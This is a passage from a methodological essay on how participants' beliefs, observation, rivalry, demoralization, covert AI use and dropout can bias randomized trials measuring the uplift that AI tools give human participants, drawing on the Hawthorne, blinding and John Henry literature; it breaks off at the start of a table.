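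Woodley and colleagues found no reactance, perhaps because few people feel that a dictator game threatens their identity. Some participants in uplift trials have more at stake. A programmer who dreads working without AI might work unusually fast with it if she suspects the researchers want to show that AI is useless. In a misuse trial, a participant who likes chatbots and fears new restrictions on them might prefer the AI arm to fail. Someone in that arm could deliberately ruin a cell culture without any skill, though the bonus in Hong and colleagues' trial gave participants a reason not to.

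### From choices to skilled work

Most of the behavior in these experiments takes no skill, so the results seem to support the earlier argument that demand effects should be even smaller on hard tasks. Mummolo and Peterson similarly argue that survey respondents who cannot produce a demand effect in a simple experiment are unlikely to produce one in a complicated experiment.

This result may not extend to uplift trials, for two reasons. First, people who refuse to change their opinions to suit a researcher may still be willing to try harder, because trying harder doesn't require them to compromise a principle. Second, a laboratory protocol is closer to a puzzle than to a political opinion. Woodley and colleagues suggest that stable preferences about generosity, morality and politics may have protected their results, and that demand may have more effect on puzzles or perceptual judgments,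 where people have no settled view.

*Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) found that people who believed they were evaluating a research-based keyboard performed better at entering text and also reported a better experience. Researchers often don't control for demand when they measure performance, because they think it mainly distorts subjective answers. The result doesn't separate the wish to please from expectancy effects, since people who think a keyboard is good may also type with more confidence. Still, it shows that a belief about a study can raise measured performance as well as ratings.

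People rarely type as fast as they can, so they can type faster by trying harder. Extra effort can improve a result only when a person has been working below full capacity. A programmer who normally works at 90 percent of her full pace could finish a 100-minute job in 90 minutes by working at full pace. She could slow down by any amount, but to finish even sooner she would have to skip something or find a better method.

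On a task that people either pass or fail, the room for improvement depends on how hard it is. Suppose that each attempt at a laboratory step succeeds with probability q, and that extra effort buys extra attempts. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

For a novice with q = 0.2, a fourth attempt raises the chance of success from 49 to 59 percent. For one with q = 0.02, going from ten attempts to twelve raises it only from 18 to 22 percent, and if q is zero, no amount of effort helps. Motivation can therefore matter most on tasks of middling difficulty, where participants have most of the skill they need. Real novices also learn from their failures, so an extra attempt could raise their chance of success by more than this.

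### When demand changes the experience itself

So far, "demand effect" has meant that participants deliberately adjust what they do. Corneille and Lush consider this too narrow. They argue that a participant who has guessed the hypothesis and wants to comply may fake the expected response, but may also imagine the expected experience until it feels real. Some people produce the experience without realizing they are doing so, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. In one experiment, participants had to say whether samples of water contained salt. All the samples were distilled water, but about 30 percent later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

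If this is right, participants' assurances of honesty do not rule out demand effects. A novice who tells researchers that the chatbot made a protocol easy to follow may be describing a real feeling that the trial helped to create. Researchers would need independent support from chat logs or test scores before using such reports to explain a measured difference.

Demand effects are less of a concern for graded outcomes, because feeling competent does not keep a cell culture alive. The feeling could still affect the result indirectly, since a novice who feels that the AI is helping may keep going after a third failure, when a discouraged one would stop. It is then hard to distinguish a demand effect from an expectancy effect, because the participant has come to share the researchers' expectation.

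Corneille and Lush's view also raises doubts about all experiments in which researchers announce the hypothesis. Orne thought that very obvious cues might work less well or even backfire. A friendly technician's relief when the AI arm does well might influence people more than reading the hypothesis on a screen. Woodley and colleagues accept that subtle cues could have different effects, but reply that psychologists would then need a theory of how such cues lead participants to bias the results.

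### An experiment on performance

A better test for uplift trials would state opposite hypotheses to people who are doing skilled work. Researchers would randomly assign participants to have AI or not, and separately assign them to read that the research team expects AI to raise scores or expects it to make no difference. Everyone would earn the same bonus for success, and the graders would know neither assignment. The key quantity would be

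D(expects help) − D(expects no help)

where a value of 3 points would mean that the stated hypothesis alone had changed the measured uplift by 3 points. The size of T would not matter, provided that the messages changed only how people behaved and not how much they could get out of the AI.

The two messages would have to describe the AI in identical words. Otherwise they would change participants' confidence in the tool as well as their beliefs about the researchers. To avoid lying, the project could recruit two teams who disagree about the likely result and name one in each message. Researchers would ask participants what they thought the hypothesis was, as Woodley and colleagues did, and log how long each participant actively worked. They should also include tasks of varying difficulty, from copying text to solving problems that most novices fail. If ability limits demand effects, a hopeful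 message should raise scores in the AI arm on the easy tasks but hardly at all on the hardest.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in D at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in total. Detecting a change of 0.4 would take 784 in total, still five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Experiments of that size aren't feasible with eight weeks of laboratory work, but they are with a few hours of programming or computer-based biology. However, a short experiment would miss any loyalty or resentment that builds up over two months.

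Researchers should also report how each message changed the average score within each arm, because the same change in D can come from either arm. If the hopeful message raised scores in the AI arm, participants there were able to try harder. If it lowered scores in the control arm, the usual argument that hard tasks protect a trial would fail, because control participants can give the researchers the result they seem to want by trying less.

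## Whether knowing one is studied or treated changes results

Participants can react to being in a trial without guessing what the researchers hope to find. Researchers have looked for such reactions in factories, schools and hospitals for about a century.

The World Bank economist Jed Friedman, in *How people respond to evaluation*, separates two reactions that often share the name "Hawthorne effect": the reaction to being observed, and the reaction to knowing one's arm, which can differ between the arms however evenly the researchers watch them. Let h1 and h0 be the changes that observation causes in the AI arm and the control arm, and let e1 and e0 cover the remaining reactions, including those to knowing one's arm. The observed difference is then

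D = T + (h1 − h0) + (e1 − e0)

Being observed biases the measured uplift only if it affects performance more in one arm than in the other. Suppose that novices read protocols more carefully when watched. This might add 6 points in the control arm but only 2 in the AI arm, where the chatbot already warns about the mistakes that careful reading prevents. The measured uplift would then be 4 points too small. It could also be too large, because participants who know that researchers will read their chat logs may check the AI's answers more than they would at home.

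Whether the effect of being observed cancels out also depends on whether the benefit of AI is measured as a percentage or in minutes. Suppose a job takes programmers 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, and that being observed cuts the time for every job by 10 percent. The times become 90 and 72 minutes. AI still saves 20 percent, but the saving in minutes falls from 20 to 18.

A French trial with 10,597 patients may be an example of a reaction that did cancel. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe how they tested posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose by about 3 percent in both arms, while it fell by 2.4 percent across the district, and the arms did not differ. Doctors who knew that researchers were counting may have offered the vaccine more often. (Practices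 that join a trial may also differ from their neighbors, so the comparison with the district is weaker than the comparison between arms.)

### What happened at Hawthorne

The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago. In 1924 the National Research Council began experiments there to find out whether better lighting made workers more productive. Over the next two and a half years, engineers varied the artificial light in departments where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much the women produced. The original lamps gave 4 foot-candles. The engineers raised this to as much as 36, and in the last phase they blacked out the windows and lowered the light in steps until it reached 1.4 for a single day.

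According to the textbooks, output rose every time the engineers changed the lighting, and kept rising when they restored the original poor light. Business writers concluded that paying attention to employees mattered more than their working conditions.

Nobody had formally analyzed the data from the lighting experiments at the Hawthorne plant, and historians believed the records no longer existed. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009; journal version 2011), they concluded that the accounts of remarkable patterns in the data were "entirely fictional".

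The legend may have come partly from the day on which the lighting was changed. The engineers changed the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each new level of lighting began on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and jumped on Mondays in the same way whether or not the lighting had changed, so the usual Monday jump could look like a response to the new lamps.

The longer trends are also misleading. In the first year, output rose to about 10 percent above its starting level, then fell back when the engineers paused the experiment in April. Output per worker across the plant was growing by only about 1.4 percent a year, so the experiment seemed to be responsible. The engineers then continued in only one room. Output there peaked around 20 percent above the baseline, but it also rose substantially in the two rooms they had left alone, and it fell in all three the following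 summer. Levitt and List attribute the summer declines to the season.

The data did show traces of a reaction. In one statistical model, output was 3 to 4 percent higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared when the model allowed for month-to-month changes in each room. Workers also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers announced, than to daylight, which the engineers didn't control, but a one-standard-deviation change in artificial light raised output by less than 1 percent.

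In a second series of experiments, which ran until 1932, researchers varied rest periods and working hours for women who assembled relays, and also studied women who split mica or assembled telephones. Textbooks again report that the women worked harder whatever the conditions. Berkhout and colleagues point out that the Hawthorne studies relied on few volunteers, and that managers removed some operators for gross insubordination. A group will probably become more productive if managers remove the workers who resist them. Levitt and List also found daily records from the relay experiments and saw little support in them for a Hawthorne effect, as Jones had in a 1992 reanalysis.

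Evidence from a later study in an American furniture factory is hardly stronger. McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, report that researchers there reassigned the foremen of seven work groups and, ten weeks later, revealed that they were running a study. Productivity rose briefly after each event, and more after the second. The original report gave no statistical tests.

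Unlike the Hawthorne experiments, an uplift trial has a randomized control arm working under the same observation, so a 3 to 4 percent reaction to being observed would mostly cancel out when the arms are compared.

### Schools, clinics and hospitals

Because of the Hawthorne story, educational researchers added Hawthorne control groups to their experiments. Pupils in these groups get extra attention or a substitute activity but not the new teaching method. If they do better than pupils who get nothing extra, attention alone has had an effect. Adair, Sharpe and Huynh assessed these procedures in a 1989 meta-analysis. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) report in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* that the early reviews of research on schoolchildren found no evidence of a Hawthorne effect. But teachers already watch pupils every day, so an experiment probably adds less observation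 for them than for a programmer who normally works alone.

McCambridge and colleagues' 2014 review covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect of being studied, all but one of them in health research. Some compared people who had filled in a questionnaire about their behavior with people who hadn't. Others compared people who knew researchers were watching with people who didn't. Twelve of the 19 found some statistically significant effect. Berkhout and colleagues later pooled 15 newer studies of doctors' practices, outpatient clinics and healthy people. Both teams expressed the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means taking part in research made no difference.

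| Studies pooled | McCambridge and colleagues (2014) | Berkhout and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14) | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.19) |
| Studies with weaker control groups | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.17) | 1.19 (0.99 to 1.44) |
| Observational studies | 1.29 | 1.80 (1.22 to 2.66) |
| All studies | 1.17 (1.06 to 1.30) | 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75) |

If half of a group would do something anyway, an odds ratio of 1.06 raises the share to 51.5 percent, while an odds ratio of 1.80 raises it to 64 percent. Much of the apparent effect therefore comes from the weaker designs. Two of the newer studies compared people who agreed to take part with people who refused, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. Among the eight newer studies with at least moderate evidence, the odds ratio was only 1.04.

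These averages combine tasks that people can do better just by deciding to, such as cleaning their hands more often, with tasks that they can't, such as estimating a baby's weight. In one intensive care study, staff used hand rub on 29 percent of the occasions that called for it when they did not know they were being watched, and on 45 percent when they did. In another study, pediatricians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections in 46 percent of unobserved cases and 17 percent of observed ones. But obstetricians who knew researchers were checking their estimates of babies' weights were no more accurate than before (about 68 percent of estimates were close either way). In a randomized trial, academic reviewers who knew they were in a study wrote reviews of the same quality as reviewers who didn't.

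This pattern fits the argument that effort changes skilled performance less than it changes simple behavior. But the pattern comes from a handful of studies, and McCambridge and colleagues conclude only that the effect depends heavily on the task and its context.

Reactions to observation may also fade. When researchers sat in on consultations at outpatient clinics, the quality of care that patients reported rose by 13 percent, then returned to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. By analogy, novices in an eight-week laboratory trial might get used to being watched within days, while people in a single two-hour session might not. But blocked access to AI would still remind control participants in the long trial every day which group they were in.

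There is less evidence on demand characteristics outside the laboratory. The 2012 review by McCambridge and colleagues found seven studies, which were too different to pool, and only one was an experiment. In that experiment, researchers told some people that eating in response to bad moods was linked to obesity, and found an effect on their food diaries only in relation to body weight. In a trial about eating fruit and vegetables, 58 British students who had worked out the aim reported much the same results as 367 who had not. The review excluded test performance and newly learned skills, the outcomes that most uplift trials measure.

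### Telling people which arm they are in

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing one's arm by giving all participants the same thing and varying only what they are told about the study. Kypri, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of study design and allocation on self-reported alcohol consumption*, did this with 6,788 students in New Zealand who drank moderately or heavily. All could open the same web page about alcohol, which the researchers chose because they expected it to be ineffective. They told one group that it was the intervention group of a trial, a second that it was the control group, and a third that the study only followed students over time.

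In the supposed intervention group, 78 percent of students opened the page, compared with 57 percent of the supposed controls. The supposed intervention group also kept it open longer, for a median of 35 seconds compared with 8. A month later, they reported drinking 3 percent less than the controls, with an interval from 7 percent less to 2 percent more, so the label may have made no difference to their drinking. The label may have been weak, since nearly four in five students in every group later described the study as following drinkers over time.

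Unlike an inert web page, an AI system can affect participants' results, so a label that makes them use it more could help or hurt them, depending on the model. Under the definition in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, this is performance bias only if participants would have used the system differently outside the trial.

Medical researchers have a stronger design. They randomly assign patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same trial and, within each version, to treatment or control. Controls in the blinded version get a placebo, and controls in the unblinded version get nothing and know it. The bias from patients' knowledge is then

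(treated − control) in the unblinded version − (treated − control) in the blinded version

If the treatment itself has an equally large effect in both versions, that effect cancels out. Most of any reaction to being observed should cancel out too, because researchers follow all the patients.

Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, found 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that allowed this comparison. Only two had all four groups. In the other ten, researchers offered patients two kinds of acupuncture or none, without revealing that one kind was fake. Let A, P and N be the average improvement with real acupuncture, fake acupuncture and no acupuncture. The patients who had real acupuncture belong to both comparisons, so the bias simplifies to

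(A − N) − (A − P) = P − N

In these trials, the bias is the difference in results between people who wrongly believed they were getting a real treatment and people who knew they were getting none.

For outcomes that patients reported themselves, such as pain, the average bias across the 12 trials was 0.56 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71), or about 11 points on the 100-point test from the earlier examples. This is more than twice the average effect Coles and colleagues found when researchers told participants the hypothesis.

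The figure does not show whether patients felt better or only said they did. It also comes entirely from trials of complementary medicine, mainly acupuncture, which involves needles, repeated visits and a practitioner who knows what the patient is getting. In the ten acupuncture trials, the average bias was 0.63. In the other two, which tested distant healing and the herbal remedy echinacea, it was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Patients probably expected less from those treatments.

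Knowing their arm also affected whether participants stayed in the trials. In trials lasting more than two weeks, about 7 percent of unblinded controls dropped out, compared with 4 percent of blinded ones. Dropout can distort a result even when the outcome is objective, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

The bias was much smaller when someone other than the patient measured the outcome. In one acupuncture trial, blinded observers timed how long 560 patients with osteoarthritis took to get up and walk. The patients' knowledge of their treatment changed the estimated effect by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval extending roughly 0.2 in each direction.

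Unblinded observers also bias results. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) on subjective scales, based on trials in which blinded and unblinded observers assessed the same outcomes. That is nearly 5 points on the 100-point test. Uplift researchers can remove this bias by blinding the graders, but not when participants rate their own speed or learning, because participants know which arm they are in.

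### Why comparisons across trials find less

A larger study, MetaBLIND, seems to contradict these results. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) examined 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis contained both blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. The researchers divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by that from the blinded trials, so a result below 1 means treatments looked better without blinding.

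| Who lacked blinding | Who reported the outcome | Ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Observers, for subjective outcomes | The same observers | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of these ratios differs clearly from 1, and the degree of subjectivity made no clear difference either. The wide intervals only partly explain the conflict. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by √3/π, a standard conversion, turns the first row into an exaggeration of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an understatement of 0.16. That interval includes the 0.17 from the distant healing and echinacea trials but not the overall average of 0.56.

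Part of the explanation must be that the treatments differ. MetaBLIND included reviews on any medical topic, and many treatments involve less ritual than acupuncture. It also included trials that compared one active treatment with another. Patients in both arms of those trials may have expected to improve, in which case knowing their arm would have mattered less.

A comparison between blinded and unblinded trials also reflects every other difference between them. If the lack of blinding exaggerated results by 0.2 standard deviations, but the blinded trials happened to use doses that worked better by the same amount, both sets of trials would show the same average effect and blinding would appear not to matter. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel*, about an Estonian trial of hormone therapy, suggests that blind and non-blind trials may end up with different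 participants even when they recruit from the same target population.

Errors in classifying trials shrink the estimated bias further. In MetaBLIND, Moustgaard and colleagues wrote to researchers when a publication was unclear about blinding, but their main analysis grouped the unclear trials with the unblinded ones. If a quarter of the trials in that group had blinded their patients, a true bias of 0.20 would appear as 0.15. Biases in opposite directions could also average out, and MetaBLIND had too little information to show whether results varied more without blinding.

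Pooling more studies makes the average effect clearer but not much larger. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies of blinding, including MetaBLIND. For yes-or-no outcomes, they put the ratio for unblinded patients at 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96), which converts to about 0.09 standard deviations, and rated this evidence low-certainty. Similarly, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* reports that effects across 540 oral health trials were 0.12 standard deviations larger when patient blinding was inadequate.

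Pitre and colleagues also note that blinding made more difference in comparisons within trials than between them. Chance alone decides who is blinded in the within-trial design, so it is better evidence that patients' knowledge causes bias, though MetaBLIND is better evidence that a bias as large as 0.56 is unusual. The MetaBLIND team thinks researchers should keep blinding, at least until other teams have repeated the study.

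### Objective scores and effort

A well-run uplift trial most closely resembles a medical trial in which patients know their treatment but the people who measure the outcome don't. The osteoarthritis trial and the second row of the MetaBLIND table both fit this description. They used very different methods, and both estimated an average bias near zero without ruling out a bias of about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. A bias that large would be 4 points on the 100-point test, or half of the hypothetical company's threshold for restricting a model.

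This comparison may still be too reassuring, because doctors call an outcome objective when measuring it takes no judgment, even if the patient can change it. Moustgaard and colleagues gave their lowest subjectivity score to both heart rate and forced expiratory volume, the amount of air a patient can blow out in one second. Reading the meter takes little judgment, but the result depends on how hard the patient blows. Most scores in uplift trials also depend on how hard the participant tries.

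A small dental trial shows how much participants' effort might affect results. According to McCambridge and colleagues' 2014 review, researchers assigned 40 adolescent patients either to what appeared to be the experimental arm of a clinical trial or to usual care, without telling the usual-care group that it was in a study. Six months later, the average plaque score was 52 in the first group and 79 in the usual-care group. The size of the difference is unreliable because each group had only 20 patients and the manipulation included a placebo. The first group probably scored lower because they brushed better, which blinding the examiners would not have prevented. The reviewers also saw no obvious sign that research participation affected self-reported outcomes more than objective ones.

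It therefore helps to ask separately whether an opinion can change a score and whether effort can.

| Outcome in an uplift trial | Can an opinion change it? | Can effort change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's rating of how much AI helped | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Hours a programmer reports for a job | Yes | Yes |
| Expert's score for a written plan | Yes, though blinding prevents favoritism | Yes |
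| Share of cells alive, measured by blinded staff | Hardly | Yes, within the limits of skill |

Suppose that 60 percent of novices would complete a laboratory task if they kept trying, with or without AI. If a quarter of the control arm, regardless of skill, gives up early, its success rate drops to 45 percent while the AI arm's stays at 60 percent. Even if blinded staff tested every sample correctly, the trial would show an uplift of 15 percentage points when the AI had no effect on novices' ability to complete the task.

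## How the arm without AI may respond

Control participants may give up, which inflates the measured uplift, or work unusually hard to show they can manage without the tool. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* warns that such rivalry tends to equalize the two groups' scores, which can hide the effect of a program that works. Textbooks commonly describe both reactions, but the original evidence for them is weak.

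### Teachers against contractors

The John Henry effect is named after a railroad worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, beat it and died of the effort. The classic article on the effect, by Gary Saretsky in 1972, is about performance contracting in schools. Under a performance contract, a school district hires a company to teach selected pupils and pays it according to their measured achievement (Hall and Stucker, *Performance Contracting in Education*, 1971). In the 1970–71 school year, the US Office of Economic Opportunity compared such companies with ordinary public schools and found that the companies taught no better.

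Saretsky thought the teachers in the control schools might have raised their own performance. The World Bank economist David McKenzie describes Saretsky's two pieces of evidence in Development Impact's *Are John Henry Effects as Apocryphal as their Eponym?* Math scores in the control schools were quite a bit higher in the year of the experiment than in the two years before, and project directors said in interviews that the control teachers were "out to show that they could do a better job than those outsiders".

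As McKenzie points out, scores could also have risen because of another reform or an abler group of pupils. To rule this out, Saretsky would have needed scores from similar schools outside the experiment. The interviews are second-hand evidence, because the directors were describing other people's motives. Rivalry is also not needed to explain why the companies did no better. Klein and O'Connor (1973) report in *A Critique of the Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment* that the companies' pupils generally had lower scores and came from less affluent families than the control pupils. The government's analysts adjusted for these differences, but if they adjusted too little, the companies would have looked less effective than they were, even without any rivalry from teachers.

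In *The John Henry Effect*, Saretsky (1975) described four evaluations in which he saw the reaction. He suggested that people in a control group may perform atypically if they think an innovation threatens their job, salary, status or usual way of working. That could apply to a programmer whose employer is deciding whether AI can replace part of her team, but not to a novice whom researchers pay by the hour to grow cells.

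### Missing out on something they wanted

The standard account of resentful demoralization comes from Cook and Campbell's 1979 textbook *Quasi-Experimentation*, but good examples are scarce. McKenzie found only two, both in a theoretical paper by Aldashev and colleagues. In a program for homeless drug users in Alabama, cocaine relapse in the control group rose by 11 percent during the experiment. In a Baltimore program that offered tutoring and job-search training, some young unemployed people in the control group supposedly became discouraged and stayed on welfare longer. Neither example shows what these people would have done if they had never heard of the program, and some drug users relapse in any case.

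McKenzie concluded that reactions by control groups are mostly unimportant, because people apply for many jobs, loans and programs, and missing one may be only a momentary disappointment. He made an exception for interventions that could change someone's life, and he conceded that researchers may have found few cases because they seldom look. Disappointment may last longer in a long uplift trial, even though eight weeks of access to a chatbot is hardly life-changing. Someone who misses out on a loan can stop thinking about it, but a control participant has to work without the tool in every session.

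There is better evidence that disappointed participants leave. In the medical trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, controls who knew they were getting no treatment dropped out more often than those on a placebo. But resentment may not be the reason, because patients on a placebo had appointments to keep, which may have kept them in the trial.

### Farmers who watched the draw

Hnilo (2026), in *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*, separated reactions to being assigned from reactions to the treatment. In Hnilo's framework, a participant's "awareness state" has three parts: whether she knows that there are different groups and which one she is in, whether she understands how the researchers assigned people, and whether she knows she is being studied. If Y is the outcome, an ordinary trial estimates

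E[Y(treated, awareness of the treated)] − E[Y(untreated, awareness of the controls)]

This equals the effect of the treatment alone only if awareness does not matter or changes both groups equally.

The experiment involved 1,667 farmers in 108 villages in Karnataka, India. The treatment was a soil test with advice on fertilizer and a subsidy for farming supplies. In 39 villages, farmers drew balls from a bag in public, and those who drew a green one got the treatment. In another 39, a member of staff read out names that a computer had picked. Everyone heard who was in which group under both methods, so the methods differed in how well farmers could follow the selection. In 15 further villages every farmer in the study got the treatment, and in the last 15 no farmer got it or knew about it. The soil results arrived weeks after assignment, so Hnilo could survey the farmers after they knew their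 group but before they had received anything.

About two weeks after the results arrived, Hnilo measured the farmers' knowledge of, and interest in, new farming information. In the computer villages, treated farmers scored 0.035 standard deviations higher than controls. In the lottery villages they scored 0.119 lower, although the soil test was the same. Treated farmers had scored almost the same under both methods, with those in the lottery villages 0.019 lower. Lottery controls, however, scored 0.135 higher than computer controls, and the change in the measured effect is the difference between these two shifts:

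−0.019 − 0.135 = −0.154

Nearly all of the change therefore came from the control group. It would equal about 3 points on the 100-point test in the earlier examples, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

The control groups already differed before the treatment arrived. Lottery controls differed from computer controls by 0.19 standard deviations on farming practices and 0.17 on managing money, and were less inclined to credit their own effort for outcomes. Treated farmers differed little between the lottery and computer groups. A joint test of the early difference between controls on the three farming measures gives a p-value of 0.0015, or 0.048 with a method that allows for the small number of village clusters. With all seven of Hnilo's measures, that method gives 0.112 before the treatment arrived and 0.426 afterwards, so the later difference could easily be chance.

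Attrition is another difficulty. Based on Hnilo's regression, about 30 percent of lottery controls missed the second survey, compared with 18 percent of treated farmers in the same villages. In the computer villages, the figures were 22 and 15 percent. Treated farmers were still waiting for their results and a subsidy, which gave them a reason to stay unrelated to their feelings about the draw. The main analysis covers only the 701 farmers who answered all three surveys, or 59 percent of those in the lottery and computer villages, so the control groups may differ partly because different people left. The trial was also smaller than the 4,000 farmers planned in Hnilo's preregistration, *RCTs and Belief Distortion* (2024).

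It is unclear how the farmers in the lottery control group felt. They sought more information, which looks like rivalry. But Hnilo's regressions show them with higher well-being than the computer controls, while the discussion of mechanisms describes them as stuck at a lower level. Only about 20 percent of farmers in the lottery villages could fully explain how the selection had worked.

Hnilo had expected a transparent draw to calm people who missed out. Aldashev and colleagues' model also predicts that public randomization causes less bias than private randomization, because people who suspect favoritism respond by making less effort. Development Impact objects that this model explains only discouragement, not the classic John Henry effect, in which the control group works harder. Hnilo's results give some reason to doubt that a visible draw is neutral, but not enough to tell whether public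 or private randomization is better.

Hnilo also tested whether awareness shifts both groups equally. One test found no evidence against this on any of the seven measures, while another rejected it on three. The second test assumes that the treatment matters at least as much as understanding the draw does, which is doubtful here because the treatment, a soil test, had little measurable effect.

### What makes each reaction likely

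Applying this to uplift trials is mostly inference. Pay is one reason to expect the arms to differ in effort, even under the same contract. Suppose that success earns a $200 bonus, and that an extra hour of work raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points with AI but by only 2 without it. The hour is worth $20 in the AI arm and $4 in the control arm. A control participant who does this calculation may stop early even if they don't resent their assignment.

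On tasks that most novices fail without help, control participants gain little from extra effort but can still give up, so e0, the belief-driven change in the control arm, is more likely to be negative than positive. On routine programming jobs, a determined control participant has more room to improve. Longer trials probably also lower e0, because it is easier to compete for an afternoon than for two months, and participants have more chances to quit.

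People also need to see a rival in order to compete. Hnilo's farmers heard their neighbors' names read out, and teachers in the control schools knew about the contractors. A remote participant may never meet anyone from the other arm, and controls who work in a separate laboratory know the other arm exists but can't see how well it is doing. Well-meaning staff can strengthen the rivalry by telling the control arm to show what it can do.

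Habit may soon matter more than any of these. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition of uplift studies as comparisons between an AI model and "status quo tools", such as internet search. For someone who uses a chatbot every day, the chatbot is itself a status quo tool. Suppose a job took a programmer 100 minutes before she had AI and takes her 70 with it. If she is out of practice and needs 115 minutes when the researchers forbid AI, the trial shows a saving of 45 minutes, though AI saves her only 30 compared with how she used to work. She may be trying as hard as ever, but many developers are reluctant to work without AI at all, which adds a motive to slow down.

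### Using AI anyway

Control participants can also obtain the tool themselves. The textbook chapter *Experiments* calls this treatment imitation and gives the example of children in a control group who fill their phones with math apps. *Principles and Guidelines* lists unsanctioned use of AI models by control participants among the threats to a trial's validity. Knowing their assignment can prompt participants to do this out of resentment, rivalry or a wish to earn the bonus.

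Suppose that 60 percent of participants complete a task with AI and 40 percent without it, a true uplift of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else, the control arm's success rate rises to 45 percent and the measured uplift falls to 15 points. Researchers who know how many people cheated can correct for this by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the arms:

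15 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 20

Economists use the same method when people don't take up the treatment they were offered, as Hnilo did for some of the farmers. But the people who cheat may be those who need help most. If only 20 percent of them would have succeeded without AI and 60 percent do with it, their success rate rises by 40 points. The control arm's success rate then rises to 50 percent, and the measured uplift is 10 points. Dividing by 0.75 gives 13.3 points, which is the average effect on people who obeyed the ban, not on everybody. The correction also assumes that being assigned to an arm changes results only through the use of AI, so it cannot remove the effects of rivalry or demoralization.

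In a misuse trial, undetected cheating by controls makes a model look safer than it is. Excluding the people who cheated would not fix this, because the remaining controls would no longer be comparable with the whole AI arm.

### When struggling participants leave

Dropout can hide an effect even if everyone who stays behaves normally. For example, a trial might have two arms of 100 people, and in each arm 50 people would score 65 without AI and 50 would score 35, for an average of 50. If AI adds 10 points to everyone's score and nobody leaves the AI arm, that arm averages 60. But if some of the weaker control participants leave, the average of those who remain rises above 50, and the measured effect is smaller than 10 points.

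| Weaker controls who leave | Average of remaining controls | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 25 | 55 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |

When 40 have left, the effect has disappeared, although AI still helps every person who uses it.

Scoring the missing people as zero exaggerates the effect instead. If 25 weaker controls leave and each gets zero instead of the 35 they would have scored, the control average falls to 41.25 and the measured uplift rises to 18.75. The same 25 departures can make a 10-point effect look like 5 points or almost 19, depending on how the researchers treat missing scores. If stronger participants leave in annoyance, averaging the remaining scores also exaggerates the effect. Researchers therefore need to know who left as well as how many. In Hnilo's trial, for example, those who left were younger and less often had livestock or registered land.

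### Telling the reactions apart

These reactions should leave different traces in the records of the control arm.

| Reaction | Time on task | Early stopping and dropout | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Longer than before assignment | Rare | More attempts, fewer breaks |
| Demoralization | Shorter | Common, even among capable people | Less effort from the first session |
| Covert AI use | Often shorter, with good results | Rare | Sudden improvement that searches and notes don't explain |
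| Difficulty alone | Long until the person stops | Common among weaker people | Repeated failures before stopping |

One way to look for rivalry is to compare how long control participants work on the real task with how long they worked on a practice task before they knew their arm, although these times may also differ simply because the tasks do. Comparing time on task between the arms would not reveal rivalry, because AI changes how long the work takes.

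The timing of dropout helps researchers tell whether people left out of resentment or because the task was hard. Someone who leaves the day after learning her assignment, before failing at anything, is probably reacting to the assignment, while someone who leaves after a fifth failed cell culture is more likely reacting to the task. If the researchers asked everyone beforehand which arm they wanted, they could also check whether controls who had wanted AI left more often than controls who hadn't cared. Any gap could still partly reflect skill, since people who expect to struggle have more reason to want help.

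Covert use is the hardest reaction to detect. Monitoring software on a laptop does not record what a participant asks a chatbot on her phone, and a sudden improvement may mean only that she has learned something. Interviews can turn up cases of any of these reactions but, like Saretsky's interviews with the project directors, they cannot establish how large e0 was. A few angry or competitive remarks show that somebody in the control arm reacted, but e0 could still be half a point or ten.

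## How the arm with AI may respond

Participants who receive an AI system usually expect it to help, and this expectation can change how they work. Those who think they can succeed may keep trying for longer, or they may put in less effort and rely on the AI. They may also accept answers they should have rejected, or overestimate how well they did.

Some of these responses raise e1, the belief-driven change in the AI arm, and others lower it. A researcher therefore can't tell from participants' trust in the tool alone whether the trial overstated or understated the tool's effect. The table gives the likely error in scores from blinded graders and in participants' estimates of how much AI helped them.

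| What a confident participant does | Uplift in graded scores | Uplift in self-estimates |
|---|---|---|
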